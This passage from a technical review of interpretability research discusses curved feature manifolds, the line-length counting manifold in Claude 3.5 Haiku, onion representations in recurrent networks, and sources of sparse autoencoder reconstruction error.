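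This also supports the additive part of the linear representation hypothesis, since the context contributes roughly the same vector whichever day follows it. The test misses common phrases such as "Monday night", where the time comes after the day, because a language model processes text from left to right and its activation at "Monday" can't reflect the next word.

The experiments make it hard to regard the ring in Llama as a continuous record of time. The activations lie along seven rays, further out when the sentence makes the day more certain, so they look more like seven ordinary features with one direction each. But they don't quite behave like features that simply add. If they did, a sentence split evenly between Monday and Thursday would activate both directions halfway and put the activation between them, whereas the activations stayed close to one day or the other.

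Gupta and colleagues object to reading meaning into the points between the days, but they don't regard the circular arrangement itself as spurious. They acknowledge that low sensitivity may not reliably identify natural activations, and that the high sensitivity between days could depend on how they drew the curve. They also chose a concept with only seven values, which makes separate states especially likely, and have not yet tried the same tests on something that varies continuously, such as color.

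## Curved manifolds and features stored in magnitude

Colors, years and the length of a line of text take many more values than the days of the week, and researchers have found that models represent them along curves too.

A representation can depart from the rule of one direction per feature in three ways. It may fill a flat subspace of several dimensions, as a position on a map would fill a plane. It may lie on a curve or curved surface, usually called a manifold, inside such a subspace, as hue would lie on a ring in a plane. Or the information may have no subspace of its own, so that no fixed set of directions separates it from the rest of the vector's contents. The irreducible features of Engels and colleagues can be planes or curves. In either case, researchers can look for the right subspace and test it by patching, but neither step works for information that has no subspace of its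 own.

### Distance along a curve

In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) proposed a theory of how these shapes relate to concepts. They define a feature as a set of values with a distance between any two of them. For example, the distance between two hues is the shorter way around the color wheel, and the distance between two years is the number of years between them. A feature that is only present or absent has a single value. An active feature contributes a vector whose length reflects how strongly the feature is present and whose direction depends on its value, whereas in the original linear representation hypothesis the direction is fixed.

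The theory assumes that a small change in value produces a small change in direction, and that no two values share a direction. The directions then form a shape that is connected in the same way as the values, though it may be bent or stretched. For example, a range of years forms a curve with two ends, and a ring of hues forms a closed loop.

A further assumption concerns distance. If two values are close together, the cosine similarity of their directions should depend only on the distance *d* between them, through some function *g*(*d*²) that falls from 1 as *d* grows. For vectors of length 1, the squared straight-line distance is 2 minus twice the cosine similarity. Since *g*(*d*²) is roughly 1 + *g*′(0)*d*² when *d* is small, a small step along the curve has a length of about √(−2*g*′(0)) × *d*. Adding up many small steps gives

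length along the curve = √(−2*g*′(0)) × distance between the values

Distances along the curve are therefore proportional to distances between the values. Straight-line distances are not, because the curve may bend back towards itself.

The bending may be useful. Suppose a model stored the year as a single number *z*, from 0 for 1900 to 1 for 1999. A weighted sum could then only rise or fall steadily with the year. If the model also stored *z*², the sum 4*z* − 4*z*² would be 0 at both ends and 1 in the middle, so a single neuron could pick out the middle of the century. With more coordinates, later layers can compute more functions of the year in one step, and the curve bends through more dimensions.

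Modell and colleagues tested the theory on twentieth-century years in GPT-2 Small, and on colors and dates in a commercial OpenAI model that turns a whole text into one vector. They measured distance along each curve by linking every point to its nearest neighbors and finding the shortest path through those links. The years came in almost perfect order (a rank correlation above 0.99), but recent years were farther apart than they would be on a linear scale. A logarithmic scale, log(2019 − year), which counts back from GPT-2's release, fitted with a correlation of 0.99. On this scale, 1989 and 1999 are 4.6 times as far apart as 1900 and 1910. The dates fitted a yearly cycle with a correlation of 0.97, while the colors fitted the color wheel less well.

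The logarithmic result is less impressive than its correlation suggests, because the researchers tried that scale after the plain one failed. Any curve that does not cross itself fits some scale perfectly, since one can define the distance between two years as the length of curve between them. A good fit therefore tests the theory only if researchers choose the scale beforehand, as they did for the dates. The distances for colors and dates also fit only after the researchers reduced the vectors to a few principal components, and the discarded components often had clear structure too.

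Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) described language models' representation of numbers as a helix that combines a straight axis for a number's size with circles like those Llama 3.1 8B uses in calendar arithmetic.

### A curve for the length of a line

The most detailed study of a model using a curve examines how the model predicts line breaks. Many texts that language models learn from have a fixed width, with a line break wherever the next word would not fit. To predict these breaks, a model has to count the characters in the current line, work out the width from earlier lines, and compare the space left with the length of the next word. It receives tokens rather than characters, so its input doesn't directly give the length of a line.

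In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. They wrapped ordinary prose to widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks with high probability at every width.

A linear probe recovered the number of characters so far in the line, explaining 98.5 percent of the variance, but the model represents this count in several dimensions rather than along a single direction. When the researchers averaged the activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150, six principal components captured 95 percent of the variation among the averages. In these six dimensions, the counts form a twisting curve that resembles a helix in the first three.

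They also had a dictionary of 10 million latents learned by a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE. Ten latents track the count. One fires when a line has about 35 to 55 characters, another when it has about 45 to 65, and the ranges widen as lines get longer. Usually two are active at once, and their relative strengths depend on where the count lies between them. The contributions of these ten latents alone closely reconstruct the whole curve, with slight kinks near each latent's direction.

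Gurnee and colleagues explain the twisting as a compromise. Giving each of 150 counts its own perpendicular direction would keep them all distinct but use 150 dimensions. Placing them all along a single direction would use only one dimension, but either the vectors for long lines would be enormous or neighboring counts would be too close to tell apart. Bending a curve through six dimensions keeps the vectors at similar lengths and neighboring counts reasonably distinct. It also causes a pattern the researchers call ringing, in which the similarity between two counts falls as they move apart, becomes negative, and then rises again. They reproduced the ringing by compressing an ideal set of 150 vectors, each similar only to its neighbors, into five dimensions. *Toy Models* found the same kind of interference between features that share dimensions.

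Two interventions tested whether the model uses the curve. The first removed the subspace from an early layer, with removal of a random subspace of the same size as the control. This greatly increased the model's error when the next token was a line break and had little effect otherwise. The second used a prompt with a limit of 50 characters per line and 42 already on the current line. The next word, "aluminum", needed ten characters including its space and full stop. In three early layers, at the last two tokens, the researchers subtracted the average vector for the true character count and added the average for a different count. Changing only the six-dimensional part was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

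### An attention head that compares two curves

As with the weekdays, patching alone can't show that the shape of the curve matters. The weights of certain attention heads provide better evidence. An attention head computes a query vector from the current token and a key vector from each earlier token. The larger the dot product of the query and a key, the more information the head takes from that key's token.

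At each line break, the model represents the width of the line that just ended on a separate curve. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads whose weights rotate the count curve relative to this width curve, so that each character count lines up with a width a few characters larger. These heads attend strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full.

A plain circle shows why this works. Suppose each character adds 2 degrees, so a width of 50 lies at 100 degrees, and the head turns every count forward by 10 degrees. A count of 45 then lands at 100 degrees, where the dot product reaches its maximum of 1. At a count of 25, the dot product is cos 40°, or 0.77. If the width is 70, the maximum moves to a count of 65 without any change in the head. With only one dimension for each quantity, the head could only multiply them, and the product would rise steadily with the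 count instead of peaking near the limit. The extra bends in the real curve make the peak sharper than on a circle.

A single head does not represent the number of characters remaining precisely enough. The first one studied, for example, responds similarly when 5 or 17 characters remain. The model has several such heads, each with a different offset, and their combined output traces a curve as the number of characters remaining changes. Two principal components capture 92 percent of the combined output's variation. Interventions on this subspace changed the model's line breaks.

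Near its end, the model represents the number of characters remaining on the line and the length of the next word in subspaces at right angles to each other. A weighted sum can then subtract the word's length from the characters remaining, and a negative result means the word won't fit. The researchers calculated a boundary from average activations, and it ranked a place where a line should break above one where it shouldn't 91 percent of the time.

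The model also has to build the curve. Five heads in the first layer each write an output that lies almost along a straight line, and these outputs add up to a curve, which heads in the next layer sharpen. A researcher who examined only one of the five heads would find an ordinary direction and miss the curve.

Anthropic has not released the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so other researchers have had to look for the curve in other models. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports that some SAE latents in open models each respond most to a middle range of positions in a line, and that automatic explanations often miss these latents' role in counting. It also found that model size alone does not determine how well a model predicts line breaks. HarmlessAI's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026), a partial replication on open models, did not reproduce every result.

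### Three ways for a dictionary to represent a curve

Claude's ten counting latents cover their curve in an orderly way, but ordinary SAEs may not treat other curves as neatly. Bhalla and colleagues studied this with a more general version of the formula in *Toy Models*:

*x* = *m*₁ + *m*₂ + *m*₃ + …

The sum is unchanged, but each *m* is now a point on a different manifold, and only a few manifolds contribute to any one activation vector. The simplest manifold is a straight ray from the origin, so the formula also covers features with one direction. Bhalla and colleagues treat the formula as a model to reason with and don't claim that real networks satisfy it.

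An SAE captures a manifold if a small, fixed group of latents spans its subspace and reconstructs every point on it. For the line-length curve, six latents would span the subspace, though seven might be necessary because activations can't be negative. The strengths of their activations would together encode position along the curve. Alternatively, the SAE can tile the manifold with local latents, each firing only on a short stretch. In a third case, which Bhalla and colleagues call dilution, many redundant latents overlap on each stretch, and no small group accounts for the whole shape. All three can give an accurate reconstruction, so the usual measure of an SAE's quality can't distinguish between them.

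They tested these ideas on artificial data made from 48 shapes: six versions each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, spiral sheets, helices, discs and line segments. Each 128-coordinate vector was the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen shapes. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on 2 million such vectors, allowing between 3 and 25 latents to be active at a time.

The SAEs captured the shapes best with about four active latents. With fewer, unrelated shapes shared latents, and with more, the SAEs moved into dilution. Even the best setting could not have captured everything exactly, because four of these shapes together span ten or eleven dimensions on average, and four latents span at most four. The benchmark is also fairly easy, because the 48 shapes need about 126 dimensions in total and the space is just large enough to hold them, whereas superposition would badly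 overcrowd it.

Bhalla and colleagues studied how Llama 3.1 8B represents concepts such as color, temperature, age, year and political bias. They steered the model in short steps from one average activation to the next and confirmed that some of the shapes affect its output. As they moved along the temperature curve, the model's description of the weather changed smoothly from cold to hot. They then trained five kinds of SAE on the same layer, and none captured the shapes compactly. Reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions, which is the sign of dilution. To represent the year, most SAEs used some latents that fired on years with the same last digit and others that fired on years in the same decade.

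If a shape is spread over many latents, researchers have to find out which latents belong together. Bhalla and colleagues recorded only whether each latent was on (*s* = 1) or off (*s* = −1) and fitted a formula from physics, the Ising model:

p(*s*) ∝ exp( Σ *J*ᵢⱼ*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ + Σ *h*ᵢ*s*ᵢ )

The term *h*ᵢ accounts for how often latent *i* fires in general. *J*ᵢⱼ is positive if two latents tend to fire together once the others are taken into account, and negative if they tend to exclude each other. A clustering algorithm then groups latents with strong links of either sign, because latents that capture a shape fire together and latents that tile it fire separately.

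This method recovered groups for temperature, color and political bias without labels. It also found a group the researchers had not been looking for, which tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific writing. That is promising because most of the curves in this literature were found by guessing the concept first. But Bhalla and colleagues call the method unreliable, since many latents respond to a mixture of things, which blurs the pattern. They regard it as a workaround until there are dictionaries whose entries are shapes.

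### What curves explain about SAE failures

Bhalla and colleagues argue that manifolds explain several disappointing earlier results with SAEs, including the finding that SAEs trained with different random seeds learn different dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose had suggested a similar cause for these differences.

Data from Llama 3.1 8B give this some support. Bhalla and colleagues compared SAEs of different designs and found that the latents' directions matched poorly, but the SAEs' responses to points on a particular manifold matched closely. Some agreement was inevitable, though, because any SAE that reconstructs a shape well has to preserve differences between its points. The study also compared different designs rather than different seeds.

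Curves can't be the whole explanation. In the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues, every feature was a single direction, and most SAEs still failed to recover them. No one knows what share of a dictionary lies on manifolds, but it would have to be large to explain why Paulo and Belrose found more than half of latents in only one of two runs.

The argument against steering with a single latent is that it points to one stretch of a curve, so pushing along it moves the activation off the curve. With the line-length latents, for example, raising the count from 45 to 55 requires strengthening the latent for 45 to 65 and weakening the one for 35 to 55. Strengthening only the first leaves both active, in proportions that may not occur for any real line. This reasoning is sound for latents that tile a curve, and it fits the uneven results of steering weekdays in straight lines. But Bhalla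 and colleagues steered only along whole manifolds, not with single latents, so they haven't shown that curves are why single latents often work poorly.

### Positions stored as magnitudes

A curve still occupies a subspace, and a point on it still has a direction. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports a stranger arrangement in small networks trained to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens, drawn from 30 symbols. The networks were gated recurrent units (GRUs), which read one token at a time and store all their information about the sequence in a single vector, the state. After the last token, the state has to contain the whole sequence.

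The researchers expected each position in the sequence to have its own subspace. They looked for these subspaces with distributed alignment search, which Feucht and colleagues later used on calendar arithmetic. They then tried to change individual tokens by patching the subspaces. When this failed for smaller networks, they tried subspaces for pairs of neighboring tokens. When that failed for the smallest networks, they tested whether position is stored as magnitude. The table gives the percentage of sequences that each kind of intervention changed correctly.

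| Units in the state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One subspace per position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| One subspace per pair of tokens | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Position as magnitude | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

In the smallest networks, a token's vector has the same direction wherever the token occurs, and the token's position determines the vector's length. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network reads it one layer at a time.

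An invented case with two tokens and three positions shows how it works. Token A has the direction (1, 0), token B has the direction (0, 1), and the network scales the three positions by 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence A, B, B is then

(1, 0) + (0, 0.1) + (0, 0.01) = (1, 0.11)

The first coordinate is larger, so the first token is A. The network outputs A, receives it back as input, and subtracts A's contribution. That leaves (0, 0.11), so the next token is B. Subtracting (0, 0.1) leaves (0, 0.01), so the last token is also B.

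No subspace holds the second token alone. Changing the first token from A to B moves the vector by (−1, 1), changing the second moves it by (−0.1, 0.1), and changing the third by (−0.01, 0.01). These movements all lie along one line, so any subspace that contains one contains the others, and patching that subspace would copy all three tokens. A linear probe can't isolate the second token either. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first gives about 1.1 or −0.9 when the second token is A, and about 0.9 or −1.1 when it is B. From lowest to highest, these values correspond to B, A, B, A, so no single threshold separates the two tokens. Other weighted sums don't help. Decimal digits are similar, since 352 contains a 5, but multiplying 352 by a constant doesn't isolate it.

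The onion needs only 30 distinguishable directions, whereas giving each of the thirty symbols a separate direction in each of nine positions would require 270, in a state with 64 units. The small networks' gates, which control how much of each new token enters the state, also fit this account. They close gradually and together as the sequence goes on, so each token is stored at a smaller magnitude than the one before. In the largest network, different gates shut sharply at different positions, which gives each position its own coordinates.

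The intervention for magnitude adds the difference between the new token's vector and the old one's, scaled for the position. In networks with 64 units, it worked 87 percent of the time, but only 21 percent when the researchers fixed, rather than learned, the parameters that determine how the scale depends on position. Since the intervention also works in large networks that have linear subspaces, its success alone doesn't show that a network uses an onion representation. The case for one in the small networks also depends on the failure of the linear methods. To check that the search method didn't cause this failure, Csordás and colleagues trained equally small networks that don't receive their own output as input, and so can't remove stored tokens one at a time. The search did find linear subspaces in those networks.

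The onion representation is additive, as Olah's note on linearity requires, because its state is a sum of token vectors. But it breaks the note's rule that a longer vector means a more intense feature, since a longer vector here means an earlier token.

There is no direct evidence of onions in large language models. Csordás and colleagues suspect that similar codes could form there, because these models must also fit many features into limited space, but they did not test any transformers. The larger networks they did test tended to use linear subspaces. Transformers also have less need to pack a sequence into one vector, since attention gives them access to earlier tokens. And the contents of an onion can be read only in order, which suits repetition but few other tasks.

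Some later results favor linear storage. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, modeled activations as sums of contents bound to positions, such as "chef" bound to "object of the sentence". For recurrent networks with 256 units, the model explained 94 percent of the variance on average, and the networks produced the right output from the modeled state almost every time. For three language models with 8 to 20 billion parameters, it explained more than 60 percent. An onion could also fit this model, as the special case in which all the position vectors point the same way. But linear probes accurately recovered the subject, verb and object from the language models' activations at the full stop, which an onion would have prevented. The language-model tests covered only simple sentences of one form and left up to 40 percent of the variance unexplained.

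### The case for linearity

Linear methods may work so often because of how transformers are built. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) point out in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that information moves through a transformer by linear steps. An attention head applies a fixed matrix to what it copies, and another fixed matrix turns the final residual stream into scores for the next token. They prove that any feature readable through such a step must lie in the same subspace in every context.

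If the step reads the feature as a weighted sum *w* · *h*, then two activation vectors that give the same reading can differ only at right angles to *w*. Therefore, for any text, only the activation's component along *w* affects the reading.

In one experiment, a small transformer trained on modular division, with an MLP in place of its linear output, reached about 95 percent accuracy. A linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20 percent, and the network's representations of the numbers did not form the circle that such networks often learn. With some random seeds, the circle did form and the probe succeeded. So a network with a non-linear output can still learn linear structure, but it does not have to.

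The theorem is correct, but Saurez and colleagues define the features it covers as those that a linear step can read, so it doesn't rule out information stored in other formats. Most layers of a transformer are followed by MLP layers, much like the network in their experiment, so a model could store something non-linearly and decode it later. The onion networks do this, although they too produce their output through a linear step. The first token is readable at once, and each later token becomes readable after the network removes the ones before it.

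The theorem also allows for curves, since the subspace may have any number of dimensions. The attention heads that compare line lengths act linearly on a six-dimensional curve. Saurez and colleagues argue separately that training favors one-dimensional features, because a model has far more tokens to predict than dimensions to represent them. Their evidence comes mainly from categories. In 86 to 98 percent of Llama 3 8B's attention heads, the vector for a name such as "France" was more similar to indirect references to its own category than to references to other categories. These tests were unlikely to reveal a curve, because a country or an animal is either the topic or not.

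Olah pointed out in his note that one can also describe a curve as a collection of directions. The ten line-length latents nearly fit this description, since blending neighboring latents reconstructs 150 values. Gurnee and colleagues accept both descriptions as valid and found the latents indispensable in practice. They first tried probing and patching without the latents and made little progress, because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly.

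But describing a curve by its local directions makes the computation harder to follow. If ten latents represent the count and ten represent the width, researchers have to explain 100 connections in the head that compares them, and can easily miss the single rotation behind those connections. Gurnee and colleagues call this a complexity tax. Researchers can avoid it if they know a quantity, such as a number of characters, by which to order the activations, but for most concepts no such quantity is known. The onion can't be described by local directions at all, because "B in second place" and "B in third place" have the same direction and differ only in length.

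## What sparse autoencoders leave unexplained

An SAE almost never rebuilds an activation vector exactly. The difference between the original and the rebuilt vector, *x* − *x̂*, is the reconstruction error. It contains whatever the dictionary fails to capture, including any features that are not directions, so it is a natural place to look for evidence against Claim 1. But it also contains the SAE's own mistakes, which are hard to tell apart from such features.

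### Two measures of what is missing

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares the error with the variation in the activations:

FVU = Var(*x* − *x̂*) / Var(*x*)

Here Var is the sum of the variances of all coordinates. A perfect SAE has an FVU of 0, and one that always returns the average activation has an FVU of 1. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had an FVU of at most 0.35.

The other measure is the rise in the model's loss when *x̂* replaces *x*. Researchers usually report it as the loss recovered, as Bricken and colleagues did:

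loss recovered = 1 − (*L*ₛₐₑ − *L*) / (*L*₀ − *L*)

*L* is the model's normal loss, *L*ₛₐₑ is its loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations, and *L*₀ is its loss when the activations are set to zero. If these are 3, 3.4 and 11, the SAE recovers 95 percent of the loss. OpenAI objected to this kind of score because it makes SAEs look better than they are.

An SAE's fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) may not reflect its effect on the model's predictions, because later layers don't use every part of an activation vector equally. Suppose a layer has two coordinates with variances of 99 and 1, and later layers read only the second. An SAE that reconstructs the first coordinate perfectly and replaces the second with its average has an FVU of just 0.01, but it removes all the information later layers use. An SAE that does the reverse has an FVU of 0.99 and leaves the predictions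 unchanged.

Some real SAEs lean towards the second case. End-to-end SAEs learn to preserve the model's output probabilities, not just the activation vector. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) points out that these SAEs generally have a large squared error but change the model's output very little.

### SAE errors and random errors

In March 2024, Wes Gurnee compared SAE errors with random errors of the same size. He replaced residual-stream activations in GPT-2 Small with either an SAE's reconstructions or random points at the same distance from the originals, then used KL divergence to measure how much the model's output probabilities changed. The KL divergence was 2.2 to 4.5 times as large for the reconstructions, depending on the layer. Shortening the original activations to the length of the reconstructions had almost no effect, so shrinkage didn't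 cause the difference.

Gurnee suggested that the comparison might be unfair because his random errors pointed equally in all directions, while real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. If the model used only half of the dimensions, about half of a random error's squared length would fall in dimensions the model ignores. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change, so the random error would raise it about half as much as an error of the same size confined to the dimensions in use. This would explain a ratio of 2, but a ratio of 4.5 would require the model to ignore more than three-quarters of the dimensions.

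Lee and Heimersheim reran the analysis with more realistic random errors. One kind was the difference between two real activations from other texts, and another was the difference between two random vectors with the same averages and correlations as real activations. In *Activation Plateaus & Sensitive Directions in GPT2* (2024), Heimersheim and Mendel had moved activations toward other activations, which subtracts part of the original. Lee and Heimersheim found that this subtraction does extra damage by itself, so they left the original activation out of their new baselines.

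Compared with these baselines, the SAE errors were generally no longer unusual. In layer 6, they changed the output by nearly the same amount as the random errors. The match was worse in some other layers, and Lee and Heimersheim did not explain why.

This result explains most of what was puzzling about SAE errors, but the errors still harm the model's predictions. If features are directions, the difference between two real activations is a combination of features, some added and some removed. An SAE error therefore does about as much harm as a combination of wrong features with the same total length.

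### Features too rare to find

In another of Anthropic's July 2024 notes, Olah worried that SAEs might never learn some features. He compared these to dark matter, which astronomers can't observe directly. A dictionary for Claude had yielded 13 million features, including some for neighborhoods of San Francisco. But Claude can also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections in the city. Olah guessed that each neighborhood has at least a hundred such places, which suggested that Claude has at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary. There could be many more if the model also has features for passages it has memorized.

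*Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites a similar gap found by Templeton and colleagues. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but the 34-million-latent dictionary trained on it had features for only about 60 percent of them.

Rare features take a lot of data to learn. A feature that occurs once in a billion tokens would appear only about eight times in the 8 billion activation vectors on which Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs. Olah thought that features below some frequency might be effectively impossible to find unless dictionary learning became orders of magnitude more efficient.

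His estimate assumes that a model needs a separate feature for each thing it knows about. A model might instead represent a coffee shop by combining features for cafés, streets and neighborhoods, much as the latent for Einstein partly broke down into more general ones. The estimate therefore suggests that many features are missing, but doesn't establish how many.

Even a billion missing features might add little to the reconstruction error. If each occurred once in a billion tokens, the reconstruction would miss an average of one direction per token. A dictionary could therefore lack most of a model's features and still explain most of the variance.

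If rare features were the only problem, the error should also keep falling as dictionaries grow. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, note that Gao and colleagues found otherwise. For dictionaries with *n* latents, the squared error was best described by a curve of the form

error = *c* + *an*⁻ᵇ

The second term shrinks as the dictionary grows, but the constant *c* remains. Gao and colleagues speculated that *c* comes from a denser component of the activations, such as random noise, that an SAE can't represent with a few latents.

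### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels and Tegmark, who had also worked on the search for circular features, studied the error itself with Smith. They called all of the unexplained variance "dark matter", whatever its cause. They examined 329 public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on about 247,000 activation vectors, fitting their predictions on 150,000 and testing them on the rest.

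In most layers, a single weighted sum of the activations explained 70 to 95 percent of the variation in the squared length of the sparse autoencoder's errors. Predictions from the token alone, or from the length of the activation vector, were much worse except in the first few layers.

If a sparse autoencoder's error consists of missing features, there is reason to expect that a weighted sum of the model's activations can predict the error's squared length. Suppose the missing features have perpendicular directions and each is either absent or present with a fixed strength *s*. The squared length of the error is then the sum of *s*² over the features that are present. A weighted sum can compute this exactly because each feature that is present can contribute *s*² to it.

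They then tried to predict the whole error vector, using a matrix *B* chosen so that *B* · *x* comes as close as possible to *x* − SAE(*x*). The prediction explained between 15 and 72 percent of the error's variance. The share was lower for larger dictionaries and for those with more latents active.

The part of the error that *B* · *x* predicts is the linear error, and the remainder is the nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues measured the remainder as a share of the variance of the activations:

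FVU_nonlinear = 1 − R²(*x*, SAE(*x*) + *B* · *x*)

R² is the share of the variance in *x* that the expression after the comma explains. If an SAE has an FVU of 0.30 and adding *B* · *x* to its output reduces this to 0.15, the linear and nonlinear errors are both 0.15.

In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, larger dictionaries had less linear error, but their nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as long as the number of active latents stayed the same. This held even for individual tokens. The nonlinear error fell when more latents could be active. In the other layers tested, it also fell somewhat as dictionaries grew, though there were too few SAEs to be sure.

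Engels and colleagues extrapolated the trends in the middle layers to dictionaries larger than any they tested. In this projection, the total error levels off above the nonlinear error, so some linear error remains at any dictionary size. If larger dictionaries would eventually reduce the FVU in the example from 0.30 to 0.22, Engels and colleagues would attribute the difference of 0.08 to features missing from the current dictionary. The remaining 0.22 would include 0.07 of linear error and 0.15 of nonlinear error.

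To explain these parts, they proposed that only some of an activation vector is a sparse sum of directions, and that the rest is dense:

*x* = *w*₁*y*₁ + *w*₂*y*₂ + … + Dense(*x*)

Each *y* is a feature direction and each *w* is its strength. The error then has three sources: features the SAE has not learned, Dense(*x*), and mistakes the SAE makes in representing the features it has learned. Engels and colleagues hypothesized that the linear error comes mostly from the first two sources and the nonlinear error mostly from the third.

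They tested this by training one new SAE on the linear error and another on the nonlinear error of a Gemma 2 9B SAE, where the two errors were about equal in size. The new SAEs left 54 percent of the linear error and 59 percent of the nonlinear error unexplained, and the latents for the nonlinear error were about 5 percentage points less interpretable than those for the linear error. Both kinds of error affected the model's predictions, since adding either one back to the reconstruction reduced the loss roughly in proportion to its size.

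These differences are in the direction Engels and colleagues expected, but they are small. The new SAE still explained 41 percent of the nonlinear error, and its latents were nearly as interpretable as the others. These results only weakly support the view that the two kinds of error have mostly different sources.

### What linear prediction can show

A linearly predictable error need not be a missing feature. Suppose a feature has direction *d*, at right angles to all the others, and the SAE has found it but always returns 0.9 of its true strength. The error is then

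0.1(*d* · *x*)*d*

This is a linear function of *x*, so *B* can predict it perfectly, but no feature is missing from the dictionary.

Engels and colleagues considered whether *B* was only correcting a uniform shrinkage, since the reconstructions for the Gemma models are about 10 percent too short. If so, *B* · *x* would point in the same direction as *x*, with a cosine similarity close to 1. They found a similarity of around 0.5 and concluded that *B* was doing more than correcting shrinkage.

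This check rules out shrinkage that affects every latent equally, but not shrinkage that affects some more than others. If four equally strong, perpendicular features are active and the SAE reconstructs one at 90% strength and the rest at full strength, the error has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with *x*. Uneven shrinkage could therefore produce the observed value without any missing features. Uneven shrinkage is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because larger dictionaries have less linear error, but how much it contributes is unknown.

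It is also wrong to assume that a missing feature causes only linear error. In the smallest case from *Toy Models*, two rare features share one line, *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂. If an SAE has a latent for the first feature only, it returns ReLU(*h*), and the error is the missing second feature. As before, a linear readout from *h* recovers only half of that feature's variance, so the other half counts as nonlinear error, even though the missing feature is an ordinary direction. With rare features and no shrinkage, the shares of the total variance are:

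| Latents learned | Total error | Linear error | Nonlinear error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

FVU_nonlinear measures how far the SAE's output is from being a linear function of its input. The error is *x* − SAE(*x*), and a linear function of *x* can always predict the first term, so anything it fails to predict must come from SAE(*x*). This measure is zero both for an SAE that has learned nothing and for a perfect one, which is why the nonlinear error rises and then falls.

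The same pattern appeared in one of Engels and colleagues' own tests. They made artificial vectors by adding random directions, and imitated an SAE with missing features by leaving some of the directions out. They introduced no other error, so if only introduced error were nonlinear, they should have found no nonlinear error. They found some, and it was greatest when they left out an intermediate number of directions. They thought random directions were a poor substitute for the structure of real activations.

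Their method worked well in a more realistic test, where the artificial vectors were an SAE's own reconstructions. Its estimates of dense and introduced error correlated at 0.98 and 0.90 with the amounts of noise they had added. They also acknowledged that the nonlinear error is only an upper limit on the error an SAE introduces. The constant nonlinear error has therefore been reliably measured in the middle layers of these two models, but the measurement doesn't show what causes it.

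### Possible sources of the constant error

*Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders* (Anders and Bloom, 2024) lists several possible reasons why SAEs perform imperfectly. Researchers might be bad at training them, more latents might need to be active, part of the signal might be dense, or the basic assumptions might be wrong. Only the last would count directly against the view that features are directions.

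Curved features could produce this kind of nonlinear error. Suppose ten latents have directions spaced evenly around a circle, and only the latent nearest to each point fires. They leave about 3.2 percent of the circle's variance unexplained, and a linear function can predict almost none of that remainder. But 20 latents would leave only 0.8 percent, so this error should shrink as dictionaries grow. Circles can explain a constant error only if larger dictionaries use their extra latents to represent other things. Higher-dimensional surfaces are a better candidate because they need many more latents for the same improvement.

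SAEs may also leave out dense features. A feature that is active on every token always takes up one of the few latents that can be active at once, so an SAE may reach a lower loss by omitting it. A plausible example is a token's position in the text. A linear function can recover such a feature if it has its own direction, so dense features explain the linear error that remains at any SAE size better than they explain the nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues suggest adding a small dense channel alongside the sparse latents to capture them.

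The SAE may also introduce error by choosing the wrong latents or giving them the wrong strengths. To test this, Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary but replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower procedure that searches for a better combination of the same number of latents. The total error fell by 3 to 5 percent, but the nonlinear error hardly changed, so a weak encoder is probably not its main cause. The limit on active latents seems a more likely cause, because relaxing it reduced the nonlinear error, while enlarging the dictionary did not.

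Activations also seem to have structure that a list of active latents leaves out. Heimersheim and Mendel found that real activations in GPT-2 lie on plateaus, where small random changes barely affect the output. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations out of SAE latents. These behaved more like real activations when the latents had realistic statistics and geometry, but they still lacked the plateaus. Giglemiani and colleagues concluded that real activations are not simply "bags of SAE latents". The missing structure could be in the reconstruction error or in the way real text makes certain latents occur together.

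### Dictionaries for a single subject

If the linear error consists largely of rare features, an SAE that covers fewer subjects might avoid it. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs on layer 20 of the two Gemma 2 models, using only medical questions and answers (about 195,000 of them, or 50 million tokens). These SAEs explained 15 to 20 percent more variance than general-purpose ones with similar numbers of active latents. Their latents included one for infectious mononucleosis and one for taste sensations, whereas the latents of a general-purpose SAE that fired on the same kind of text frequently tracked words such as "often" and "get".

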